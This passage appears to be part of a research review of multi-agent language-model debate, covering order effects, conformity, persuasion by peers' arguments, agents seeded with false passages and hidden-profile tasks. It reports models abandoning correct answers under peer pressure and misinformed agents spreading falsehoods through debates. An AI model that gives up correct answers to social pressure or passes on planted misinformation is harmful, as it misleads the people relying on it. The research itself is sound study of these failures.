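The prompts barely changed the models' accuracy when they worked alone, so they seem to have worked by changing how the agents responded to each other. On the question about the metal key, the less agreeable strong agent kept its correct answer and argued that the key's thickness follows from the shaft's diameter. Both weak agents switched to its answer in the next round.

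More influence for the strong agent didn't always make the group more accurate. With a less agreeable strong agent and unprompted weak ones, influence was 68.4% and accuracy 68.1%. With the same strong agent and more agreeable weak ones, influence rose to 71.4% but accuracy fell to 67.2%. The difference in accuracy is small, but influence should help only up to a point. If the strong agent's original answer won every disagreement, the group would score close to the 62.3% that the strong agent scores alone. For the group to do better, the strong agent has to give up some of its wrong answers, and it has less reason to do so when the weak agents defer to it.

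Letting the strong agent speak first gave an accuracy of 68.8%, slightly above the best result from a personality prompt. Both approaches require knowing which agent is stronger. A prompt would be more useful when the speaking order can't be changed.

The extraversion prompts had less predictable effects. They told agents to present their reasoning either assertively or cautiously, and the assertive agents generally wrote more. But both the high and low extraversion prompts reduced the influence of whichever side received them by three to four points. One possible reason is that both prompts described how the agent should update its answer if it chose to revise, which may have made revision more likely.

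Yao and colleagues tested a wider range of personalities in simultaneous debates, with eight levels from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony ahead of accuracy. Groups did worst when every debater was strongly agreeable, and best when they combined troublemakers and peacemakers. This fits the results from sequential debate, where a strong agent that resisted helped the group, but accuracy fell when the weak agents resisted too. In judged debates, the judge's agreeableness made little difference.

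### Why the last solution in a prompt can carry the most weight

In simultaneous debate, no agent speaks first, but each agent still reads its peers' solutions in some order. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, tested whether that order matters. Ten copies of a model answered a question independently, then read one another's solutions and revised once. Zhang and Liu's team used the answer key to place agents with correct solutions last, an arrangement they call "Truth Last".

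This made some models much more accurate. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 41.2% to 64.0% on logic puzzles and from 25.2% to 48.0% on questions about geometric shapes. GPT-4o-mini gained 3.2 and 4.0 points on the same tasks and nothing on MATH500. Accuracy was lower when the correct solutions came first than when they came last.

In a further experiment, they chose logic puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B got right about half the time, collected 40 correct and 40 wrong solutions to each, and varied the order in which the model read them. On one puzzle, about the ages of seven vehicles, the model was right every time after reading 40 correct solutions. Adding ten wrong solutions at the end reduced its accuracy to 50%, adding 20 reduced it to 22%, and adding all 40 reduced it to zero. When the 40 wrong solutions came first and the 40 correct ones last, the model was right 94% of the time. In the counting model, these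 two orders would give the same result, because the numbers of correct and wrong solutions are equal.

Even a single solution at the end of the list could change the model's answer. When correct and incorrect solutions to the same puzzle alternated, the model was right 100% of the time after one solution, 6% after two, 94% after three and 4% after four. The swings became smaller as the list grew.

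These results favour the last position, while the sequential debates of Xu, Hooi and Qiao favour the first. The experiments vary different things:

| Experiment | What changes with the order | Best place for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Who revises first, after both agents have answered alone | Second |
| *When Order Matters* | Who answers without having read anyone else | First |
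| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Where finished solutions stand in the prompt | Last |

Speaking order affects what the agents write, because a late speaker may adopt an answer it has just read and never contribute its own. Presentation order affects only how much weight the model reading the solutions gives each one, since the agents have already written them all.

Both effects can occur in the same debate. Suppose two weak agents answer 8 in the venue problem and the strong agent speaks last. Its message should be more persuasive because it is the most recent one when the next round begins. Speaking last therefore helps the correct answer if the strong agent has kept its answer of 10, but reinforces the error if it has already switched to 8.

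Since nobody knows the correct answer in a real debate, Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested a method that places the most common answer last. It produced smaller gains, raising Qwen2.5-3B from 41.2% to 50.0% on logic puzzles, still below the 54.0% from self-consistency. When the majority is wrong, this method also puts the wrong answer in the most persuasive position. Shuffling the agents before the debate did not significantly change accuracy compared with a fixed order, which is expected if a random order helps wrong answers as often as correct ones.

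Presentation order may affect stronger models less. Small models made much larger gains, and Qwen-plus gained nothing on logic puzzles, where it already scored 94.0%. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar contrast outside debate, in a test of ten models, including recent ones. When models searched for evidence step by step, putting a document that supported a wrong answer first in the search results made nine of them more likely to adopt that answer, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the outset, only one showed a detectable order effect.

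## What changes an agent's mind: asking again, a peer's answer, or a peer's argument

An agent can change its answer because of a peer's argument, the peer's answer alone, or just a request to think again. Early experiments didn't separate these causes. Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, took problems that ChatGPT had solved and had a second copy of ChatGPT play a user who believed an invalid solution. They ran two conversations per problem, one opened by ChatGPT and the other by the simulated user. On 41.6% of the GSM8K problems, ChatGPT agreed to a wrong answer in at least one of the two conversations.

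ChatGPT gave way in 36.0% of the conversations it opened and 12.3% of the others, much like the strong agents in the previous section that lost accuracy by going first. On a test of formal logic, however, it gave way less often when it went first. Uncertainty explains little of this behavior. Even on GSM8K problems that ChatGPT solved in all nine further attempts, it gave way 35.1% of the time.

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested the same idea with newer models and no insistent user. After a model answered an MMLU question correctly, they showed it one argument for a wrong option, with a neutral introduction. Llama-3.1-8B dropped 97.3% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 dropped 23.4% and Qwen3.5-35B dropped 17.5%. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so these models may drop fewer correct answers in normal use.

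Across seven models, one-sentence arguments overturned 48.4% of correct answers and ten-sentence arguments overturned 50.2%. Because length made so little difference, much of the effect may come from the answer an argument supports. Testing this requires one condition in which the peer gives an answer without an argument, and another in which the model is asked again with no peer involved.

### Three ways of asking again

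Hao and colleagues did both, using the three conditions described in the first section. They gave 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions to five copies of GPT-4o and studied 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. This gave them 5,200 agent-question pairs.

Agents changed their answer in 37.0% of cases when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers and 50.6% when they also read their peers' reasoning. Without the first condition as a control, the whole 50.6% would look like an effect of debate.

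The 37.0% is high partly because copies of the same model had already disagreed on these questions. The wording of the request also matters. On all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. An agent may take the word "reconsider" as a hint that its answer is wrong.

The next table sorts the changes by the least information that produced them.

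| What the agent did | Cases | Harmful | Corrective | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Kept its answer alone, but adopted a peer's after seeing only answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Kept its answer in both of those conditions, but adopted a peer's after reading the reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

In another 1,687 cases the agent never changed its answer, and 143 cases fit none of these patterns.

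Agents that reconsidered on their own made 1.6 corrections for every harmful flip, the best ratio of the three. The ratio was 1.2 when agents adopted a peer's bare answer and 0.9 when they changed their answer only after reading the peer's reasoning. The slight excess of harmful flips in the last row could easily be chance. That row also leaves out agents that had already changed their answer after seeing the bare answers, so it doesn't measure the full effect of reading arguments.

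The prompts may have made the peers' reasoning more persuasive than it would be in a standard debate, because they included the agent's own earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it. In the venue problem, A would see B's argument for 8 but not its own argument for 10.

The 960 adoptions in the second row probably overstate the effect of peers' answers. An agent that keeps its answer on one request might change it on the next even without seeing peers' answers, so some agents will have kept their answers in the self-reflection control by chance. Seeing peers' answers raised the total number of changes by only 513, from 1,923 to 2,436. In 1,094 cases the agent changed its answer only when it saw its peers' answers, and in 581 only when it was alone. In some of those 581 cases, the agent may have kept its answer when it saw its peers' answers because they shared it, and in others by chance.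 A second run of the self-reflection control would show how much of the 960 is due to chance.

The control, in which a model reconsiders alone, matters even more for comparing models. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% after seeing its peers' answers, so seeing them seems to have made it less likely to change its own. Counting only the changes made during a debate would make Qwen3-Plus look easily swayed by its peers.

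### Whether a correct answer was available

In the cases where the agent kept its answer when alone, it was right in 1,466 and wrong in 1,811. The right agents adopted a peer's wrong answer 20.1% of the time, and the wrong agents adopted the correct answer 19.3% of the time. The second rate understates how often a correct peer helps, because 891 of the 1,811 wrong agents had no correct peer. Among the 920 that had at least one, 37.9% adopted the correct answer.

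This comparison is still uneven, because right agents had more support. Three of the four peers shared the agent's answer in 52% of the cases where it was right, but in only 29% of the 920 where it was wrong. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents with equal support. These are the shares, in percent, that switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Harmful, answers only | Corrective, answers only | Harmful, with reasoning | Corrective, with reasoning |
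|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4 | 60.1 | 95.9 | 75.8 |
| 1 | 41.6 | 47.9 | 61.3 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 34.0 | 24.9 | 43.5 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 18.9 | 6.5 | 14.8 |
| Weighted average | 24.4 | 33.1 | 32.1 | 40.4 |

The average weights each row by how common that level of support was among right and wrong agents combined, and it uses the same weights for both groups. With these weights, correction exceeds harm by 8.8 points when agents see only answers and by 8.3 points when they also read the reasoning.

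The first row is an exception. A right agent whose four peers all disagreed with it was more likely to change its answer than a wrong agent in the same position. Of the 98 such right agents, 94 adopted a wrong answer after reading their peers' reasoning. All 98 had kept the correct answer when they reconsidered alone, so the peers clearly influenced them. Wynn and colleagues couldn't establish that without this control.

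*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) seems to contradict the overall result. Qu, Fu and Hu showed four small models the answers of six invented peers, without any reasoning. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers. When all six were correct, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones.

The claim in the title rests mainly on a comparison with mixed groups, in which three peers gave the correct answer and the other three gave three different wrong ones. Relative to those groups, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful flips by 47.3 points, while unanimous correct peers raised corrective flips by 18.8. Because the correct answer already had the most support in the mixed groups, this comparison makes the increase in harm look larger and the increase in correction look smaller. Comparing the two unanimous groups directly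 leaves a gap of 11.4 points. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model gets wrong are likely to be harder, and a bare answer doesn't help the model solve them.

The two studies therefore agree better than they first appear to. Qu and colleagues' models, which faced unanimous opposition, gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, and so did GPT-4o when no peer shared its view. When at least one peer did, GPT-4o moved more readily towards the correct answer. Individual models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5-7B followed the six peers more than 95% of the time whether they were right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% of its correct answers and corrected only 5.0% of its wrong ones.

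Wrong peers can also damage a vote without changing any correct answers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, models that had started with a different wrong answer switched to it 56.8% of the time. These switches can give one wrong answer enough votes to win, which rarely happens when errors are scattered.

### Better individual answers, the same vote

On the questions where the GPT-4o agents disagreed, their individual accuracy was 36.9% at the start and 42.2% after they reconsidered alone. It was 44.5% when they saw their peers' answers and 45.9% when they also read the reasoning, which is 3.7 points higher than after reconsidering alone.

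Exchanging reasoning made the group's vote no more accurate than having the agents reconsider alone. Over all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 76.22% of the time at the start and 77.35% after the agents reconsidered alone. It was also right 77.35% of the time after the full exchange of reasoning, which used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 wrong majorities but made 107 correct ones wrong.

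The scores are exactly equal by coincidence, since the margin of error on their difference is 0.6 points either way. But it makes sense that individual gains didn't improve the vote, because agents that join a correct majority raise average accuracy without changing the group's answer. Suppose three agents correctly answer 10 in the venue problem and two answer 8. If the two switch to 10, individual accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, but the majority answer was already right.

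This balance of gains and losses is similar to what the counting model predicts, although individual accuracy did rise. The experiment covers only one exchange among copies of one model, so it doesn't show what would happen with more rounds or a mix of models.

### How many peers it takes

Hao and colleagues tested how the number of correct answers GPT-4o sees affects whether it corrects itself. They took 250 cases in which it was wrong and had stayed wrong when reconsidering alone, then showed it four answers they had chosen, without reasoning. GPT-4o ended up right in 5.6% of cases when none of the four was correct, 14.0% when one was correct and the other three gave the same wrong answer, 61.2% when two were correct, and 89.2% when three were. Most of the increase came when the correct answer drew level with the wrong one, so GPT-4o seems to have relied heavily on the count.

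Similarly, models abandon correct answers more often when more peers give a wrong one. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, by Zafar Hussain and Kristoffer Nielbo, compares the average effect of one wrong peer and of four across 23 models. One wrong peer overturned 11.2% of correct MMLU answers, and four overturned 22.8%. On SimpleQA, the figures were 42.5% and 71.0%. When one member of the group gave the correct answer, the four-peer rates fell to 15.3% on MMLU and 54.9% on SimpleQA.

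Some of the overturned answers were lucky guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at correct answers that models had kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Models changed their answers most often on subjects where they were least accurate, but the larger models in the study were no less likely to do so than the smaller ones.

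*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports a clearer difference by size. Each model faced seven peers, and the researchers varied how many of them were allies who gave the correct answer. These are the percentages of cases in which models went along with the wrong answer:

| Models | No allies | 1 ally | 2 allies | 3 allies | 4 allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 4B) | 27.8 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 15.2 | 3.5 |
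| Medium (7B to 14B) | 10.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Large (27B and above) | 7.1 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The large models became steadier with each additional ally, but the small and medium ones hardly benefited until the allies were close to a majority. So in a debate among small models, one other agent with the right answer may offer little protection.

In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) asked 12 open models which of two coloured squares matched a third, using only images that each model judged correctly by itself. They then told the model that up to ten other participants had chosen the wrong square. Most models became steadily more likely to agree as the number grew, and some agreed almost every time. Models conformed more when the comparison was harder. For Qwen2.5-32B, the model they studied most closely, conformity fell markedly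 once a fifth of the participants answered correctly. Press reports in August 2026, such as Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), covered the experiment.

Bellina and colleagues also told the models either that the other participants would see their answer or that it would stay private. Most models conformed more when the answer was public. The other participants' answers give the same information about the squares in both cases, so that information can't explain the difference. This result is some of the best evidence that models respond to social expectations as well as to information. However, the models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't check the colours in writing first.

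More peers don't always have more influence. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten peers were often no more persuasive than five. The content of the peers' answers mattered more than their number. Models readily adopted answers close to their own but almost never distant ones. In Hao and colleagues' debates, enlarging the group from three agents to eleven had no consistent effect on the share of stable agents that adopted a peer's answer. A larger group can also include more agents who support an agent's answer, not only more who oppose it.

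### One wrong answer, with and without an argument

Hao and colleagues separated the effect of an argument from that of the answer it supports by keeping a wrong answer fixed and changing only how a single peer presented it. The peer gave the answer alone, asserted that it was correct, added empty reasoning, or argued for it with a plausible but wrong solution to the question. The empty reasoning consisted of general remarks, such as that the option suited the context and had no obvious flaw. In the venue problem, empty reasoning would be a claim that 8 fits the question best, while a plausible argument would be B's equation and its point about the fixed fee.

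These are the percentages of cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer:

| How the peer presented the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Empty reasoning | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Plausible wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

All three models adopted the peer's wrong answer most often when it came with a plausible argument. Compared with empty reasoning, a plausible argument raised adoption by 8.8 points for GPT-4o, 25.4 for DeepSeek and 18.0 for Qwen3-Plus. Empty reasoning had no consistent effect compared with a bare assertion. It made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer and DeepSeek less likely.

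We can learn little about ordinary debates from these percentages, because the researchers took all 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had appeared to switch from right to wrong after reading its peers' reasoning. They also told each model in the prompt that its previous answer had been the correct one. For GPT-4o, this was true in only 253 cases. In 193 of the others, its real first answer had been the same wrong answer that the peer was now defending, so the peer was often arguing for a mistake GPT-4o had already made. DeepSeek and Qwen3-Plus faced questions chosen for GPT-4o's weaknesses, so their lower percentages don't prove that they are harder to mislead in general.

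A second version of the experiment, with different materials, included a condition without a peer, in which GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 8.2% of the time. A bare answer from a peer raised this to 63.6%, an answer with empty reasoning to 65.6%, and an answer with a plausible argument to 77.8%. The large effect of a bare answer and the further effect of a plausible argument both held up, but the added effect of empty reasoning on GPT-4o nearly disappeared.

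The plausible arguments were about 100 tokens longer than the empty ones, which might explain part of their effect but seems unlikely to explain all of it. In Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment, longer arguments made two of the seven models significantly more likely to change their answers but had no consistent effect on the rest. The choice of model mattered far more than length in that experiment. When the researchers exchanged arguments between models, the model reading the argument accounted for 76.7% of the variation in answer changes, and the model that wrote it accounted for 12.0%.

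In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, peers who said they were certain were less persuasive on all three tests than peers who gave only an answer. On MMLU, four peers who gave a bare wrong answer overturned 22.8% of correct answers, while four who said they were certain overturned 18.6%. Four who added a one-line reason overturned 24.9%. A one-line reason added much less than the plausible arguments did, perhaps because it gives the reader less to follow, and perhaps because nobody had selected these questions for susceptibility.

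Models still take some account of an argument's quality. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested objections from users and found that those with more reasoning changed more answers, whether or not the reasoning was correct. But in every setting, models changed their original answer less often when it was right. An argument for a wrong answer is therefore at some disadvantage, but it can overcome this if it is detailed and plausible.

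### Why a warning didn't help

Hao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for agents adopting too many wrong answers. They told agents not to change an answer merely because other agents disagreed, and to change only if they could give a concrete reason why their own answer was wrong and the alternative was better.

They aimed the warning at the 20% of cases in which an agent seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. They predicted this using only information available before the exchange, such as how many peers shared the agent's answer and how the other answers were divided. Given one agent that would adopt a peer's answer and one that wouldn't, the prediction ranked the first as more likely to do so about 80% of the time.

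With the warning, harmful adoptions in this group fell by 1.4 percentage points, corrections by 2.1, and switches between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy didn't measurably change. The researchers could predict which agents would change their answers, but not reliably whether the change would help. When they tried to predict harmful adoptions alone, the ranking was correct only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

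The same warning worked well when the researchers chose whom to warn using the answer key, which isn't available in a real debate. They picked agents that were correct, had stayed correct when reconsidering alone and were at high risk of adopting a wrong answer. With the warning, these agents' accuracy after seeing their peers' answers rose from 42.5% to 57.1%. Because the agents all started with correct answers, the warning couldn't prevent them from correcting a mistake, so any added resistance helped.

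The warning in this test told agents to have a concrete reason for changing their answers, but they saw only their peers' answers, which don't provide one. A warning might make agents more selective about changing their answers if they could also examine their peers' reasoning, but the experiment didn't test that.

Other prompts have the same drawback. Hussain and Nielbo tested five that asked for an immediate answer, and none made models better both at keeping correct answers and at accepting corrections. The strongest earlier method, which asks the model to reflect on its answer, added 7.9 points to the share of correct MMLU answers that models kept when peers were wrong, but took 15.3 points off the share of errors they fixed when peers were right.

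The exception was having the model work through the question step by step after seeing the peers' answers and before giving its own. On MMLU subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer, this raised resistance to wrong peers by 7.2 points and acceptance of correct ones by 9.6. The derivation gives the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers. On GPQA and SimpleQA, where the models couldn't reliably derive the answer, the method had the same drawback as the others.

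Step-by-step reasoning helped less in Qu and colleagues' experiment. Against six wrong peers, it cut harmful flips from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made the models less likely to accept corrections. The models had reasoned step by step before they saw any peer responses, and that reasoning stayed in the conversation, so a model that had reasoned its way to a wrong answer could keep relying on the same argument.

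### Recent models that argue but don't move

The agents in Qian's debates on opinion questions rarely gave up the option they started with. These agents included the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling as well as versions of GPT-5.6. They often endorsed what their peers said, which may explain much of this stability. Qian therefore secretly instructed one agent in a pair to oppose the other's central conclusion. The share of the other agent's replies that expressed at least some disagreement rose from about a quarter to more than three quarters. But that agent changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

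Arguments did have a subtler effect on one of the models. Qian asked Qwen3.8-27B to rate its own earlier statement from 1 to 7 after reading either the opposing argument or neutral text of about the same length. The average rating was 5.5 after the argument and 6.8 after the neutral text. The argument lowered the model's rating of its stated reasons but didn't change its conclusion. Inkling's ratings hardly changed.

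Stating an answer seems to have made an agent less likely to change it. After reading only the question, Qwen3.8-27B assigned an average probability of 45.9% to the option it later chose. Once its own answer was in the conversation, that average rose to 93.0%. For Inkling, the average rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. This fits the evidence from sequential debates that some agents are much harder to sway after answering independently.

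Fairly recent models can still be misled on factual questions. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.1 gave up nearly a quarter of its correct MMLU answers after a single wrong argument.

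## One agent with false or partial information

In the debates described so far, all the agents worked from the same question, and errors came from their own reasoning or memory. In practical systems, agents often read different material, such as web pages or company documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), for example, proposes a method in which each agent reads one retrieved document and then sees only a summary of the group's answers. An agent that reads a false document can reason correctly and still reach a wrong answer.

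The venue problem shows why a false premise is harder for a peer to detect than a faulty inference. Agent A can find B's original mistake, leaving out the cost of food, by rereading the problem. But B might instead have read a web page that wrongly lists food as included in the first venue's fee. Given that premise, 200 = 25x is the right equation and 8 is the right answer. A can check every step of B's solution without finding an error, because the error is in a page that A hasn't seen. To find it, A would have to read the page, find another source, or compare the claim with what it already knows.

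Models don't always make that last comparison. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, cite a digital forensics case in which an examiner based an interpretation of file timestamps on a false claim about Windows 10. Most models confirmed the interpretation, although they had the knowledge to object.

### Giving one agent a false passage

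Becker and colleagues tested debates in which every agent tries to be right but some have read a misleading passage. They used three sets of questions. Questions in CWQ (Complex Web Questions) are about facts that take several steps to find. In ETHICS, agents judge whether most people would consider an action ethical. In WinoGrande, they use common sense to choose which of two words fits a gap in a sentence.

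For each of 1,142 questions, Llama-3.3-70B wrote a believable false statement that pointed to a wrong answer without stating it. It then rewrote the statement in eight styles, including rumor, satire and conspiracy theory. One question was which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855. The answer is Cambodia, and the misleading statement is about tourists who confuse the dialing codes of Vietnam and "the country with calling code 856", which is Laos.

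Many of these passages weren't very misleading, so two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7-Flash, checked them. The debates used only questions for which both models agreed that the plain false statement contradicted the correct answer and supported a wrong one. For WinoGrande, whose scenarios are fictional, the statement only had to support a wrong answer. This left 98 CWQ questions, 114 ETHICS questions and 183 WinoGrande questions. On ETHICS, the selected statements lowered Llama's accuracy by 57 points and the rejected ones by 14, so the debates show the effect of unusually misleading statements. The two checking models also took part in the debates, but the selected statements also misled Llama, which didn't help select them.

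When a single agent answered all the questions, a relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 points, depending on the model and the question set. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler changed accuracy by at most 6 points, with one exception, and relevant true passages raised it. The style of the false passage made little difference. The harm therefore came from the passage's false claims, not from its tone or the extra text.

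### Debate and voting with the same exposure

In the main experiment, three copies of a model debated for at least three rounds and then voted. Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a vote among three independent answers from the same model, with the same number of them exposed to the passage. Any difference between the two therefore comes from the debate itself and not from the agents that hadn't read the passage. A comparison with one misinformed agent working alone would have made debate look very robust, because two of the three debaters never read the passage.

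The table shows accuracy in percent. The first results column compares a single agent without the passage and with it. The other two compare having no misinformed agents with having one in three misinformed.

| Questions and model | One agent alone | Vote without debate | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ, Llama-3.3-70B | 53.3 → 31.5 | 53.1 → 51.7 | 51.0 → 48.0 |
| CWQ, GLM-4.7-Flash | 42.4 → 7.4 | 45.9 → 38.8 | 48.0 → 39.5 |
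| CWQ, GPT-OSS-120B | 52.7 → 19.4 | 52.0 → 47.6 | 54.1 → 47.6 |
| ETHICS, Llama-3.3-70B | 88.6 → 32.6 | 89.5 → 87.7 | 90.4 → 80.7 |
| ETHICS, GLM-4.7-Flash | 87.3 → 23.0 | 88.6 → 85.1 | 87.7 → 77.8 |
| ETHICS, GPT-OSS-120B | 86.3 → 32.1 | 86.8 → 84.8 | 88.6 → 73.1 |
| WinoGrande, Llama-3.3-70B | 84.2 → 58.4 | 85.2 → 81.8 | 83.1 → 73.6 |
| WinoGrande, GLM-4.7-Flash | 80.4 → 34.5 | 84.7 → 77.8 | 87.4 → 75.4 |
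| WinoGrande, GPT-OSS-120B | 83.0 → 38.6 | 81.4 → 80.3 | 85.2 → 74.5 |

The passage lowered a lone agent's score by 22 to 64 points. When one of three agents was misinformed, the group's score fell by 3 to 16 points with debate and by 1 to 7 points when the agents voted without debating.

On ETHICS, debate spread the falsehood, and all three models ended 7 to 12 points below a vote among agents with the same exposure to it. On WinoGrande, Llama ended 8 points below the vote and GPT-OSS 6 points below, while GLM's 2-point deficit was within the margin of error. On CWQ, debate neither contained the falsehood nor measurably spread it. After a correction for the study's 72 comparisons, only the differences for GPT-OSS on ETHICS and Llama on WinoGrande remain significant, but debate wasn't significantly better than the vote in any of the nine cases.

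Accuracy fell least on the factual questions, even though a peer can't check a false fact by reasoning, possibly because the models already knew some of the facts. The groups were also right on only about half of the CWQ questions before any agent read a passage, so they had fewer correct answers to lose.

On ETHICS, debate made the vote less accurate by spreading errors across the agents. Between the first and third rounds, the share of misinformed agents giving the intended wrong answer fell from 53–64% to 31–47%, as many corrected themselves, while the share among uninformed agents rose from 16% to 26–31%. With one misinformed agent and two uninformed ones, that is about one wrong answer per debate in both rounds. In the first round, the two uninformed agents were usually right and could outvote the misinformed one. Once the errors had spread across all three agents, two of them were more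 likely to be wrong on the same question. As in the counting model, debate can make the vote worse while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged.

### Why the misinformed agent looked persuasive

In an earlier set of debates, Becker and colleagues always had the misinformed agent speak last, and it seemed very persuasive. They measured how often uninformed agents that disagreed with a peer had adopted that peer's answer one round later. On CWQ, Llama agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer 60 percentage points more often than an uninformed peer's. The gap was 45 points for GPT-OSS but only 1 for GLM. The effect remained when the analysis was restricted to the most misleading passages.

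When the misinformed agent spoke in a random position, uninformed agents on CWQ were, after the first round, 6 to 25 points less likely to adopt its answer than that of an uninformed peer who disagreed with them. On ETHICS and WinoGrande, the difference was 22 to 44 points. Part of this difference arises because an uninformed peer who disagrees is usually right. By the third round, the difference was within the margin of error.

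The misinformed agent's speaking position made a large difference to how often its peers adopted its answer:

| Position of the misinformed agent | Adoption of its answer |
|---|---|
| First | 0–17% |
| Second | 8–33% |
| Last | 24–62% |

The debate format probably explains much of this pattern. Only the first speaker answered without seeing another answer, and the others had to improve on the current solution or agree with it. If the misinformed agent spoke first, peers that found its answer convincing could adopt it immediately. Peers that still disagreed at the end of the round had already rejected the answer once, so few adopted it later. If the misinformed agent spoke last, its peers first read its answer at the start of the next round, so the measure captured all their first reactions. Its message was also the most recent one they had read, which can give a solution extra weight, as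 in the earlier experiments on order among honest agents.

The misinformed agent caused most of its harm by disagreeing often. In the first round, it disagreed with a given peer in 50–93% of cases, compared with 7–39% for an uninformed agent. This gave peers more chances to switch to its answer, though they were no more likely to switch in any one disagreement.

A misinformed agent that speaks last is especially harmful if the last speaker's answer becomes the group's decision. Under this rule, which Becker and colleagues call consensus, accuracy on ETHICS with one misinformed agent was 65–71%, compared with 73–81% when the group voted.

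### When most agents have read the falsehood

Debate did better than voting when two or all three agents had read the false passage. With all three misinformed, GLM scored 44.2% on ETHICS after debate and 20.2% with a vote alone. Debate also raised GPT-OSS's scores on all three question sets, by 10 to 13 points. But Llama did worse with debate on WinoGrande, scoring 51.7% compared with 58.7% without it.

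These gains may not come from the exchange between agents. Each debater had at least three chances to reconsider, while each independent voter answered once, and there was no self-reflection control. Debaters also received the passage in their role description, whereas independent voters read it at the end of the prompt, after the question, where it may have had more influence. If so, the comparison favoured debate, which makes its losses with one misinformed agent stronger evidence against it. Debate also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, around ten times as many as the vote.

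The gains were far too small to undo the harm. When every agent was misinformed, the debate still ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't read the passage. Uninformed peers also rarely corrected a misinformed agent. In five-agent debates on WinoGrande, only 10–36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the correct one.

True information spread more easily than false information in some cases. On WinoGrande, giving one agent a passage that supported the correct answer produced 48–81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage caused 25–28% of the loss from giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on CWQ, and absent there for GLM.

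### Facts that only one agent has

An agent that holds only part of the evidence can also mislead a group, even if it has read nothing false. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that different members hold.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, use an evacuation as one of their examples. Four agents must choose between West City, East Town and North Hill. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and that a mudslide blocks the driveway to North Hill. Each agent also knows one more fact:

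- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- The truck has reported a fire that is blocking all traffic.

The first two facts together mean that the bridge may soon flood, and the last two mean that the tunnel is closed. The villagers should therefore walk up North Hill. No agent can work this out alone, and the agents don't know that the others have different information.

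Anthropic ran a similar test on several of its Claude models in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, in situations such as hiring someone or buying property, and then voted. Each model was tested in 400 episodes. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

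Li and colleagues found a similar gap across 15 models from several developers. On 65 tasks, groups averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%.

A group could fail because agents don't share their private facts or because their peers ignore those facts. To find out which, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in the first round. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. The main problem was therefore that agents didn't share the facts, since they could use them once they had them. Prompting agents to share all their information wasn't enough to fix this. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents given such a prompt reached only 46.7% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for an agent that had everything from the start.

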